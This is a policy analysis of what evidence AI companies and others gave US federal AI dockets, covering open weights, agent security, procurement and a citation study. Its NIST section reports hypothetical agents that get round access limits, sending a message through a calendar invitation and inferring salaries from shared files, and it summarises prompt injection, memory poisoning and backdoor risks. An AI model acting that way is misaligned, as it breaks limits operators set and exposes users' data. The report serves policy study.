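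This was direct evidence on marginal risk, but Meta could not have filed it in March because the company was still training the model in April. A second round of comments in the summer might have helped, but a promise of confidentiality would not have.

The Johns Hopkins example was recent and entirely public, so anyone could check it. Evo's developers released the model in late February 2024. Within a month, according to the center, someone had retrained it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The example was directly relevant to how long a developer's precautions last. However, Evo had only 7 billion parameters, too few to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

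Engine's contribution addressed costs and competition. Startups that build on other companies' models may see failures that the original developers never hear about, but the quoted passages mention none. It is impossible to say whether Engine's members had no such evidence or kept it private.

### What would have counted as evidence of marginal risk

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for models with open weights than for closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition. And it had to come from future open models and go beyond the risk from those already released, since restrictions work best on weights that nobody has downloaded yet.

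Suppose a new open model gives a novice correct instructions for one step in making a toxin. Under these tests, the model adds no marginal risk if the novice could get equally good instructions from a closed chatbot, a web search or an open model released a year earlier. To prove marginal risk, a commenter would have needed to compare the new model with all three.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. On July 30, it announced a policy of "embracing openness", recommending that open weights remain unrestricted for the time being while the government actively monitored the risks (NTIA, 2024).

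### Whether confidential filings could have changed the conclusion

NTIA explained that most research on what open-weight models can do uses models that are already out, and that it offers little help in judging future ones. Before a release, the developer controls who can test the model. NTIA also thought that open models were likely to match the abilities of leading closed ones within months or years. Some of the most useful evidence in early 2024 was therefore in the internal test results of companies building closed models, which a company would normally treat as proprietary.

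NTIA recommended that the government collect the kind of information that the agency had told commenters to leave out. It wanted data from developers, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. It noted that monitoring would require secure storage for research using proprietary data, and it said the government should compel audits and disclosures if appropriate.

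NTIA's report stated without qualification that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. The endnote to that sentence cites a possible counterexample, Google's protein-structure model AlphaFold, but no supporting study. On the same page, NTIA said it was unclear how the weapons-related information available from open models compared with what users could get from closed models and search engines. A developer that had privately run this comparison could have confirmed or corrected the first statement.

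Other research that NTIA lacked had probably never been done. NTIA wanted to know how hard it would be to trick a future closed model compared with adapting an open one. It also questioned whether information is the main obstacle to building a weapon, since a would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. No company could settle these questions from its own files. NTIA wrote that measuring the marginal risk would be extremely difficult even with perfect forecasts of what models will be able to do.

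Some evidence of misuse was held by someone other than the developer. NTIA's example of criminals using Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details came from a press report of findings by CrowdStrike, a security company. Meta may have had little to add, because it cannot watch what people do with weights they have downloaded. OpenAI could describe the hackers who used its models only because they did so on its servers. A confidential channel for developers would therefore collect more evidence about the misuse of closed models than of open ones, and security companies and victims would have to use it too to fill the gap.

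The order's definition also left out the models behind some well-documented harm. People were already using open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. NTIA discussed this at length, but it had to extrapolate from models outside its remit because no open image generator then had more than 10 billion parameters, not because any evidence was secret.

NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before it would support restrictions, so a confidential filing could have overturned the main recommendation only by showing a serious danger. Developers of closed models had a commercial reason to supply such evidence, since restrictions would have hurt their open-weight competitors. According to the Open Source Initiative, a16z warned NTIA in its comment to be wary of claims about the risks of open models from companies trying to protect themselves from competition.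 S.C. Johnson had a similar incentive when it broke with the rest of its industry over CFCs.

If OpenAI had found that its models gave substantial help with weapons, it could at least have hinted at this in public to strengthen its case for closed release. The quoted passages contain no such hint, which is weak evidence that the company had no decisive result in March 2024. The evidence is weak because an alarming result would also have embarrassed OpenAI, which was selling access to the model, and because the details would have been dangerous to publish.

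Officials may have known more than the docket contained. NTIA held two public events and did other outreach, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, sent it a response in May 2024, well after the deadline. A developer could also have briefed the agency privately, with no record on Regulations.gov. A confidential option would most likely have let NTIA be more precise about how far open models lagged and whether current models helped with weapons, without changing its recommendation against restrictions.

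### After the report

NTIA included a template for deciding when new evidence should lead to action. It grades a weapons risk by how much training someone would need to build the weapon with a model's help, and by how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build it with legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. To grade a model this way, evaluators would start by red-teaming leading open and closed models.

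The recommendations had no legal force. The Commerce Department proposed requiring reports from developers of the most capable models in September 2024, but President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had led to the recommendations, on January 20, 2025.

Some of the monitoring NTIA recommended went ahead in another form. NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test leading models. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that September the center published an evaluation comparing open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. NTIA had recommended this kind of comparison between open and closed models. The center could download DeepSeek's weights and run the tests itself, so it needed no confidential filing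 from the company. To test an unreleased model, the center needs the developer's cooperation.

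## The NIST docket on AI agent security, 2026

On January 8, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, published *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked the public how to make AI agents secure. An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions such as sending emails, editing files or buying things, sometimes with no human checking each step. Commenters had until March 9, twice as long as NTIA had allowed.

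CAISI was interested in three sources of harm. An attacker can manipulate an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read (indirect prompt injection). Someone can plant a backdoor in the model. A model that nobody has tampered with can also do damage, perhaps because it pursues the wrong goal. CAISI did not want comments about people using agents to carry out cyberattacks, so a lab that left out such cases was following instructions.

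### Asking for case studies while ruling out secrets

NIST encouraged commenters to provide "concrete examples, best practices, case studies, and actionable recommendations" from their experience with agents. Anyone relying on studies or data that were "not widely published" was supposed to attach copies. But NIST said it would post all relevant comments "without change or redaction", and that commenters should therefore leave out confidential business information. It accepted comments only through Regulations.gov. A company could have phoned the CAISI official named in the notice, but NIST offered no procedure for confidential material.

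A commenter could follow both instructions by submitting a working paper that few people have read, since it is not widely published and its authors may be happy to have it posted online. The instructions conflict when evidence is unpublished because it is confidential. Suppose a company's agent reads a malicious web page and sends a customer's files to a stranger. NIST wanted case studies of how such attacks get through, but once the company had removed its secrets, officials would learn little more than that the attacks are possible, which they already knew because CAISI's own staff had demonstrated agent hijacking a year earlier.

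Several of the questions were hard to answer well without operating records. NIST asked how to detect security incidents after an agent is in use, how mature the available defences are, and how far companies can undo an agent's unwanted actions in practice. In question 3(c), it also asked which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if made public, and how to keep them secure between parties. The question concerned what model developers should tell the companies that build on their models, but it shows that officials understood the risk of publishing security information. Because this was an RFI, they were free to accept a confidential copy of a response alongside a redacted one.

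The posting rule does not fully explain the missing data. NIST did not ask companies how many incidents they had had or how often their defences failed. Most of its questions were about methods, practices and research priorities, which commenters could answer with general advice.

### Anthropic's account of harm without an attacker

Anthropic (2026) filed its comment on the last day. Its main argument was that NIST's guidance assumes a human culprit, either an outsider attacking the system or a user deliberately misusing it. An agent can also cause harm while it is working properly, staying within its permissions and trying to do what the user asked. Anthropic gave three examples:

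- A user tells an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person. The user means only emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either.
- An agent with no access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent barred from the human resources system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

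None of these fits NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident, which comes from a federal statute and centres on events that endanger, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. In the salary example, the agent had permission to read every document it used. Anthropic also pointed out that all seven examples in NIST's guide to incident response begin with "an attacker". A NIST draft of April 2024 named misaligned goals as a risk, but NIST dropped the language from the final version in July.

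Anthropic gave no dates, products or frequencies for its three illustrative examples, and did not say whether any were based on real events. Its argument about definitions hardly depends on these details, since the gap exists whether or not it has caused an incident. But they matter a great deal if NIST has to decide how much effort to spend on the problem, because an agent that misreads one request in a million needs a different response from one that misreads one in a hundred.

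Anthropic was more explicit about the source of its list of attacks, which covers prompt injection, the planting of false information in an agent's stored memory, and the compromise of outside tools that an agent relies on. Anthropic said it had drawn these from its security research and red-teaming "rather than observed incidents", which it called the usual order for a technology at this stage. The statement applies to these three kinds of attack and not to the email, calendar and salary examples. It describes how Anthropic compiled the list and does not mean that the company had never seen an incident.

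Anthropic's comment includes no figures from red-teaming, such as the share of attacks that succeed. Its figures instead describe how people use its model, Claude. On the most complex tasks, Claude stops to ask for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice its rate on the simplest ones. Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more. These figures are useful for designing human oversight because they suggest that people supervise by stepping in rather than by approving each action. They were already public, since Anthropic took them from its own published research, which it linked to in the comment.

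The same-author comparison counts linked material as disclosed, so by that measure none of this is missing evidence. The best candidate for missing evidence is in a passage about Claude in Chrome, an agent that browses the web. Anthropic released it first to roughly a thousand paying subscribers and said that what it learned from their use shaped the safeguards it built before a wider release. It did not say in the comment what it had learned. The company therefore had relevant experience by March 9 and left out the details, but this doesn't establish that they were secret. A company may think a policy comment is the wrong place for product findings, or publish them separately.

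Anthropic mentioned that CAISI, the office running the docket, had tested several Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement, so officials there had seen firsthand some of what the company's comment left out.

### What other commenters filed

In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) surveyed the docket for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, and counted over 80 substantive comments. By their account, Microsoft wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks and agreed with Anthropic that the definition of an incident does not suit an authorised agent that causes harm. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. The survey gives Microsoft and Google only about a line each, too little to show whether either also filed data. It lists OpenAI's comment as answering all nine questions that NIST had marked as priorities but does not describe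 the answers.

Three other comments can be compared more closely with Anthropic's. One is from the Frontier Model Forum (2026), a nonprofit supported by companies that build frontier models. Another is from Perplexity, a startup that runs AI agents for search and web browsing. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a lightly adapted, published version of Perplexity's comment. The third, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Princeton University, 2026), is by five Princeton researchers.

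| Comment | Incidents | Failure rates or other measurements | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three illustrative examples | Usage figures from its published research | Define harm by uncompromised agents; collect and share data |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | None | Research and guidance in five areas, including prompt injection |
| Perplexity, by Li and colleagues | Public records of flaws in another product | None from its own service | Several layers of defence, at least one using fixed rules |
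| Princeton University | Two publicly known chatbot failures | Findings from tests of 14 models, with the data in a public preprint | Standard reliability tests; anonymous incident reports |

The Frontier Model Forum had the most potential to pool evidence because it draws on the expertise of several developers. In its three-page letter, the Forum called prompt injection an unsolved weakness and one of the industry's biggest challenges, but it did not indicate how often such attacks succeed against its members' products. The research it linked to includes the Princeton group's preprint, which reports outsiders' measurements of the industry's models.

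The Princeton researchers had tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They ran each task five times, reworded requests without changing the meaning, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were. Agents given the same task under identical conditions often produced different results. Many handled faults well, such as a service timing out, but failed when a request was worded slightly differently. Most could not tell which tasks they would complete and which they would fail.

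Repeated runs matter because two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose both succeed 90% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of tasks, so its operator can learn not to assign it those tasks. The other has an independent 10% chance of failing on every attempt. It will succeed on five attempts in a row at the same task only 59% of the time (0.9^5), and its operator can't predict which attempt will fail. Researchers at Princeton University found that between early 2024 and late 2025 accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. They thought critical infrastructure would need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, which no agent came close to.

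This was the most informative of the four comments on failures, and nothing in it was confidential. The researchers had already released the preprint, so filing took them almost no effort. They did not need the labs' files because they could run the models themselves. But they could not measure from outside how agents behave with real customers, data and attackers.

Other failure rates in the docket also came from published work. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology both cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

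### Figures that only an operator has

Li and colleagues wrote that their advice drew on running agents for millions of users and thousands of businesses, but their examples of real security incidents came from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant whose flaws appear in a public vulnerability database. One of those attacks did not depend on the AI model's behaviour. The examples show that attacks on agents were no longer purely theoretical by March 2026, even if Anthropic had compiled its own list from research.

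One part of the comment shows what a confidential filing might have added. Many companies try to stop prompt injection with a detector that scans what the agent reads and flags anything suspicious. Li and colleagues warned, without giving figures, that when attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even if the detector seldom makes a mistake.

Take a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, and suppose an agent reads a million pages:

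| Share of pages containing an attack | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

The detector is equally accurate in both rows. Assuming one page per task, an operator who blocks every flagged page will interrupt about 105 harmless tasks for each attack stopped in the first row, and about one in the second. To judge whether to recommend such a detector, NIST therefore needs to know both its accuracy and how often agents encounter attacks in ordinary use. Academic tests do not measure the latter.

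Perplexity was in a good position to estimate that rate, at least for attacks it had recognised. Publishing the estimate might have shown attackers how much gets through, and customers might have taken a high number as a sign of a weak product. Both risks would have been smaller with a private copy for CAISI. It is unknown whether Perplexity had a reliable estimate in March 2026 or would have shared one. The company had published at least some of its research on the subject, since Li and colleagues cited its study of prompt injection against browser agents.

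Some commenters drew more directly on attacks they had dealt with. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against spam, malware and other online abuse, said its recommendations on limiting agents' access came from its members' experience with compromised systems. Such advice brings some of the underlying evidence into the docket, but readers can't check that evidence or tell how many cases it includes.

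The incidents involving OpenAI's agents happened in the months after March 9, so they do not count as evidence missing from this docket.

### NIST's summary and the calls for information-sharing

In May 2026 CAISI's staff published an overview of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to the overview, commenters widely agreed that agents pose new security threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. They also agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. The abstract describes what NIST received as "input" on threats, defences and possible government support, and mentions no incident counts or failure rates.

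Agreement among commenters is fairly weak evidence of how serious a threat is, because many of them sell security products or hope to influence the standard. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several companies were promoting their own technology as the basis for identifying agents online, and that whichever design NIST picks could give its owner a lasting advantage. Anthropic also had interests to defend. It urged NIST to support open standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which it had created and then given away, and it objected to intermediaries charging agents for access to websites. A public docket is a good place for such arguments because competitors can see and answer them, but it gives companies much less reason to report their own failures.

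Many commenters nevertheless wanted someone to collect those failures. Riggs and colleagues list help with information-sharing among the roles that commenters saw for government, along with practical guidance and the promotion of standards. The proposals differed in who would see the information:

- Anthropic wanted NIST to act as a clearinghouse and to encourage companies to share data on agent use, security incidents and how well different controls work. It said that what individual companies learn often stays inside them.
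- Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a database of AI vulnerabilities like the public one for ordinary software, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam.
- The Agentic Futures Initiative preferred the information-sharing centres through which companies in an industry already warn one another about threats.
- Princeton University's researchers wanted anonymous, structured reports modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which aviation workers report safety problems.
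- Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposed a technical system for overseeing agents as they run, intervening and reporting incidents.

These requests are the strongest sign in the docket that useful evidence was staying inside companies, and Anthropic, itself an AI company, said the same. They don't show that the posting rule was the reason. A company that wants everyone to share incident data may still prefer to see its rivals' reports before filing its own, and being able to file confidentially with NIST would not by itself overcome that hesitation. Confidential filing also would not meet the main aim of most of these proposals, which was for companies to learn from one another. NIST would have had to turn the private reports into something it could share.

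### A name for the missing category

NIST later took up the kind of failure that Anthropic had described. In undated slides for a workshop on AI incidents, NIST proposed separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm from AI misuse or malfunction. In October 2026, it issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on it.

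The definition would probably cover two of Anthropic's three examples, if the agents' actions were significant. The agent that sends a message through a calendar invitation gets around a limit on its access to email, and the one that works out salaries gets around its exclusion from the human resources system. The agent that deletes too many emails is a harder case, because it misunderstands an instruction but doesn't evade any limit. The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic's comment led to the definition, since officials had seven more months of incidents and private discussions to draw on. But a lab could argue about definitions in public without giving away any secrets.

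## White House requests on AI purchasing and the AI Action Plan

Government agencies can sometimes learn what an AI company won't publish when they buy from it. For example, an agency choosing a chatbot for its staff can ask bidders for unpublished test results and reject any that refuse. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for these agencies, used a public docket to ask how they should buy AI and told commenters to leave out confidential information. A year later, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, went further and required commenters on its AI Action Plan to declare that their documents contained no confidential information.

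### OMB's request for information

OMB published its request in the Federal Register (2024) on March 29, 2024, and accepted responses until April 29. Executive Order 14110 had directed OMB to align agencies' AI contracts with new rules on how agencies use AI, which OMB issued at the same time as the request. The federal government bought more than $100 billion of information technology in 2023, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024).

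In the notice, OMB told commenters to leave out confidential material, including personal details and companies' proprietary data, along with anything else they would not want the public to see. It warned that it might release submissions "in their entirety, including any personal and business confidential information provided", so a company that ignored the instruction could not count on officials to redact its secrets. OMB took responses only through Regulations.gov and asked for no more than eight pages. It wanted only links to material already online, whereas NIST later asked for copies of little-known studies.

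Several of the ten questions were about how agencies should obtain evidence from vendors. In Question 5, OMB asked what documentation, data, code and models vendors might provide to show that they met its rules. In Question 6, it asked which tests the vendor should run and which the agency should run itself. A vendor could answer both in general terms, so the confidentiality rule was probably less of a problem for OMB than for NTIA.

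Private evidence could still have improved the answers. Suppose a vendor knows that its own tests miss half of the serious faults its customers later find. OMB would have a good reason to make agencies run their own tests, but the vendor would be unlikely to disclose that figure in a public comment.

### Who answered

Nine of the comments give an idea of the range of senders:

- **Business groups:** SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments to the Office of Management and Budget’s Request*.
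- **Smaller companies:** OpenPolicy (2024), a technology company that helps businesses of all sizes take part in policymaking.
- **Civil society and think tanks:** CDT (2024), a digital rights group; The Leadership Conference (2024), a civil rights coalition; the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writing jointly with the privacy group EPIC; and the think tank behind the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement* (2024).
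- **Research organisations:** MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that works for federal agencies, and Pitt Cyber, a University of Pittsburgh institute.

Some commenters described the basis for their advice. The Chamber cited its own report on savings from modernising federal IT, Pitt Cyber cited interviews with state and local employees, and MITRE cited its projects for defence, civil and intelligence agencies. None of these is a vendor's test result, failure record or price. This is only a rough indication, since a comment can contain figures that do not appear in its introduction.

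No large vendor wrote any of the nine in its own name. Trade associations represent such companies but are unlikely to supply failure data under any confidentiality rule, because their members compete with one another and would first have to share their results with the association. MITRE has seen federal purchasing from the inside and could pass on general lessons to OMB, though probably not the vendors' data behind them.

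In July 2024, OMB met with trade associations and large and small AI vendors to discuss the comments. The White House (2024) summary of the meeting covers market research and how far agencies should standardise their contracts. It does not mention test results or failures, though a vendor could have raised them in private.

### What reached the 2024 memo

OMB's director, Shalanda Young, signed the resulting memo, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), on September 24. The memo covered most of the subjects in the RFI but did not mention the RFI or cite any response to it. The overlap is weak evidence that the responses influenced the memo, because OMB had chosen the subjects before anyone answered.

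For its earlier rules on how agencies use AI, OMB published a draft, received 208 submissions and explained its response to them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It appears to have published nothing similar for the purchasing RFI, so outsiders cannot tell which comments, if any, changed the memo.

Young told agencies to use contracts to obtain much of the information that OMB had told commenters to leave out. When an agency bought generative AI for general use across the organisation, the contract had to require the vendor to document its tests, its red-teaming results and the steps it had taken to fix problems. Where practicable, the documents had to be detailed enough for the agency to reproduce the results. Young also encouraged agencies to have the documents cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information.

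As far as practicable, agencies had to require vendors of AI that could affect people's rights or safety to have a process for reporting serious incidents. Vendors had to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing an incident had occurred, or in a timely manner depending on its severity. Each agency decided what counted as serious.

The red-teaming requirement covered new contracts only if the agency invited bids at least 180 days after the memo, which meant from March 23, 2025. On April 3, the new OMB director, Russell Vought, replaced the memo with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The requirement had applied to new contracts for only 11 days, so few vendors can have handed over red-teaming results because of it. The incident-reporting terms were in place a little longer, since agencies had to add them to the relevant contracts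 by December 1, 2024.

### What a vendor can tell a buyer

A test report has much stronger legal protection in a bid than in a comment. The Procurement Integrity Act bars officials from disclosing the contents of a bid before they award the contract. Another statute generally bars agencies from releasing competitive proposals under FOIA unless the proposal becomes part of the contract. Even then, Exemption 4 can protect confidential commercial information.

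A vendor also has more reason to be open when bidding for a contract than when responding to an RFI. It gains little by revealing a weakness in an RFI response, but a buyer can compare bidders and mark down one that hides its results. This restores some of the pressure to disclose that officials remove when they tell everyone to leave secrets out of a public docket.

Suppose a company offers the Department of Veterans Affairs a medical chatbot and includes test results showing that it gets doses wrong 2% of the time. The department can demand a fix or choose a rival. But the OMB officials deciding how much testing every agency should require may have only a general comment from the company's trade association.

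Buying offices do not always get this much information. The Brennan Center and EPIC named a lack of vendor transparency as one of two key gaps in federal AI purchasing. A company that resells another developer's model may never have seen the developer's tests, and Young asked for information about underlying models only "to the extent it is available to the vendor". Buyers also focus on their own needs, so a department buying software to summarise letters has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon, even though Young encouraged agencies to cover that risk.

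### Whether the evidence travels to OMB

Purchasing data was hard to combine even before agencies began buying much AI. OMB's *Fact Sheet* (2024) on acquisition data counted more than 170 contract management systems across government. Young and Vought each tried to get agencies to share more of this data, and Vought returned to the subject in *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026), a memo on IT purchasing generally.

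| Memo | What agencies might share | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Lessons from AI purchases, including problems found in the products | All executive agencies, and the public where possible |
| April 2025 | Contract clauses, negotiated costs and good practice | Executive agencies only, through a website |
| March 2026 | Prices paid and how much agencies use what they buy | OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA) on request, and other agencies |

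The 2024 arrangement came closest to giving OMB safety evidence from vendors. A council of agencies' chief AI officers was to choose what to collect, in consultation with OMB, and Young told it to consider "issues discovered in procured AI". But she did not require agencies to forward incident notices or red-teaming reports. The two documents agencies had to send OMB were about how well their own officials were coordinating.

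The website planned in 2025 could hold model clauses for obtaining test documentation. These clauses would help an agency ask for test results, but they would not include what earlier agencies had learned. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, still recommended that agencies collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases, which suggests that those lessons were not spreading reliably.

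Vought's 2026 memo gave OMB a firmer way to collect commercially sensitive information from vendors, through the agencies that buy from them. He wrote that "contractors may have information that the Government needs" and told agencies to put disclosure terms in new contracts, without limits on sharing between agencies. OMB used the terms to save money. They covered prices and usage, and he did not mention safety tests or failures. An official who has read a worrying test report can still call a colleague at OMB if the contract and the law allow it, but none of the three memos required this.

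OMB does not appear to have requested public comment on AI purchasing in 2026. It set policy by memo instead. *OMB Memo Outlines Contractual Requirements to Ensure Compliance With Unbiased AI Principles* (Edwards, March 2026) covers one of these memos, on contract terms for "unbiased AI principles." The public comments that year went to GSA, which buys for much of the government and had drafted an AI clause for its contracts.

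Large vendors, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote to GSA in their own names to object to parts of the revised clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). One of the main complaints was that the clause might exclude open-source AI. GSA made some of the changes that industry groups had requested and set the new terms to take effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

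### The AI Action Plan declaration

OSTP asked for priorities for a national plan that President Trump had ordered in January 2025. Its request appeared on February 6 as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Commenters could send up to 15 pages by email or post until March 15.

Every response had to state that it was "approved for public dissemination," that it contained "no business-proprietary or confidential information," and that the government could reuse its contents "in developing the AI Action Plan and associated documents without attribution." In the notice, the government also asked people not to send proprietary information, since it might post their responses online or release them under FOIA.

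OSTP's required declaration was stricter than OMB's warning. A company could have ignored the warning, filed a confidential test report with OMB and accepted the risk of publication, and officials would at least have had the report. To send the same report to OSTP, the company would have had to make a false declaration or break the rules by omitting it. An employee of an AI lab would also have found it hard to declare a document about unpublished work "approved for public dissemination" without asking the employer.

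The declaration would probably also weaken a later Exemption 4 claim, because the company would have told the government in writing that nothing in the document was confidential.

But the declaration applied only to the document. A lab with 100 unpublished tests could omit them all and still sign truthfully, and OSTP did not ask commenters whether they had left anything out.

The government posted 10,068 responses. NITRD, the federal research coordination office that handled them, reports that it removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions and "worked to remove" proprietary, copyrighted and sensitive personal information, so it evidently did not rely on the declarations alone. It does not say how much proprietary material it found, if any, but whatever it removed had already reached the government.

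Some of the best-known commenters sent arguments about policy, which is what OSTP had asked for. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* includes only passages about open-source AI, so they are not a representative sample. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one. IBM argued that open models attract more scrutiny, which makes people more likely to find and fix their flaws. IBM releases open models and could have supported this claim with a count of the flaws outsiders had found in them, if it kept one. Some records of those flaws might have been confidential, but IBM could probably have published a total safely.

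The Action Plan, released in July 2025, did not bind federal agencies. Three executive orders issued with it did, according to *AI in every home* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One of the orders, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set out the unbiased AI principles that OMB later turned into contract terms.

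## What commenters cited in 40 federal AI dockets

Few of the company comments described so far contain new measurements, but the sample is too small to show whether companies in general supply less evidence than other commenters. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources that commenters cited in 40 federal AI dockets and found that businesses cited fewer than any other kind of organisation. But most citations point to something already public, so the count is only indirect evidence about what companies kept private.

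### From 13,698 comments to 2,664

The University of Washington researchers searched the Federal Register for eight terms such as "frontier model" and "open weight model". From 208 results, they kept the 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These dockets came from 10 agencies, included both proposed rules and RFIs, and had 13,698 comments. Agencies had not made 146 comments public, so the team requested them under FOIA. A FOIA request would not normally produce a confidential attachment that Exemption 4 protects.

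They then dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of which came from individuals. They also removed mass-campaign duplicates, supplementary material and files with little readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

The discarded material included spreadsheets and every attachment after the first. The team reviewed all 165 submissions with several attachments and found that the extra files were mostly duplicates or supporting documents, such as research papers and news articles. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of what commenters themselves cite, but a company that filed test results might well have put them in a spreadsheet or an appendix.

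The AI Action Plan docket probably supplied most of the original comments, and it required commenters to declare that their filings contained nothing confidential. Tran and colleagues downloaded some comments from NITRD, which handled the plan's responses. If those included all 10,068 responses, the plan's docket accounted for nearly three quarters of the comments before the cuts.

The team used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find citations and checked its work against 101 hand-annotated comments. About 82% of the citation sentences it extracted were correct, and it found about 90% of those the annotators had marked. For links, footnotes and references, both rates were around 80%. These errors would bias a comparison between businesses and universities only if the model made them more often in one group's comments.

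The final count was 26,540 citations. Websites made up 54%, research articles 20%, government documents 19% and legal sources 6%.

### Who cited what

Longer comments contain more citations, so raw totals would partly reflect which groups write longer comments. Tran and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate how many citations each group would include in comments of equal length. They left references and restated questions out of the word count, and adjusted for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once. They estimate that doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4.

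In the table, the last three columns compare each group with businesses. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | Citations expected at typical length | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.67 | 1.13* | 3.33 |
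| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.15 | 5.57 | 2.84* |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.19* |

The four groups at the bottom cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and the differences among those four were not statistically significant. Universities stood out for citing research, with a ratio that Tran and colleagues give as 8.16 in a chart and 7.84 in the text. The coefficients in the paper's appendix work out to 7.84, so the chart may come from a slightly different version of the model. The discrepancy is small compared with the chart's margin of error, which runs from 4.6 to 14.6.

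The appendix lists only 26 dockets for this model, although the model includes all 2,664 comments. The paper doesn't explain why the other 14 are missing. Some may have had no comments left after the cuts, in which case the results cover fewer than 40 dockets.

Preprints (papers posted before peer review) accounted for 41.9% of citations to research. This share did not differ reliably between groups after the researchers adjusted for length and repeat commenters. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Commenters of every kind were therefore willing to give officials recent, unsettled findings if those findings had already been posted.

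Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all the self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. About half of the business comments contained a self-citation, a rate that did not differ reliably from other groups'. Businesses are evidently willing to use their own material as evidence once it is on a website or in a paper.

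### Why businesses might cite so little

Withholding is one possible reason, since a company that removes its internal tests may be left with mostly assertions. But citation counts are weak evidence of withholding, because Tran and colleagues counted only explicit markers such as links, footnotes and references, and told the model not to infer citations from context.

Suppose one developer cites 30 news articles in its comment but leaves out five alarming test results. Another reports, without citing anything, that its safeguards failed in 12% of unpublished tests. A citation count gives the first developer a score of 30 and the second a score of zero, although only the second has given officials new safety evidence.

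A company may also make its case outside the docket. Tran and colleagues point out that the AI industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research that found organised groups had extensive influence both before and during the formal comment period. A company that has already briefed officials may see little reason to repeat its evidence in a public comment.

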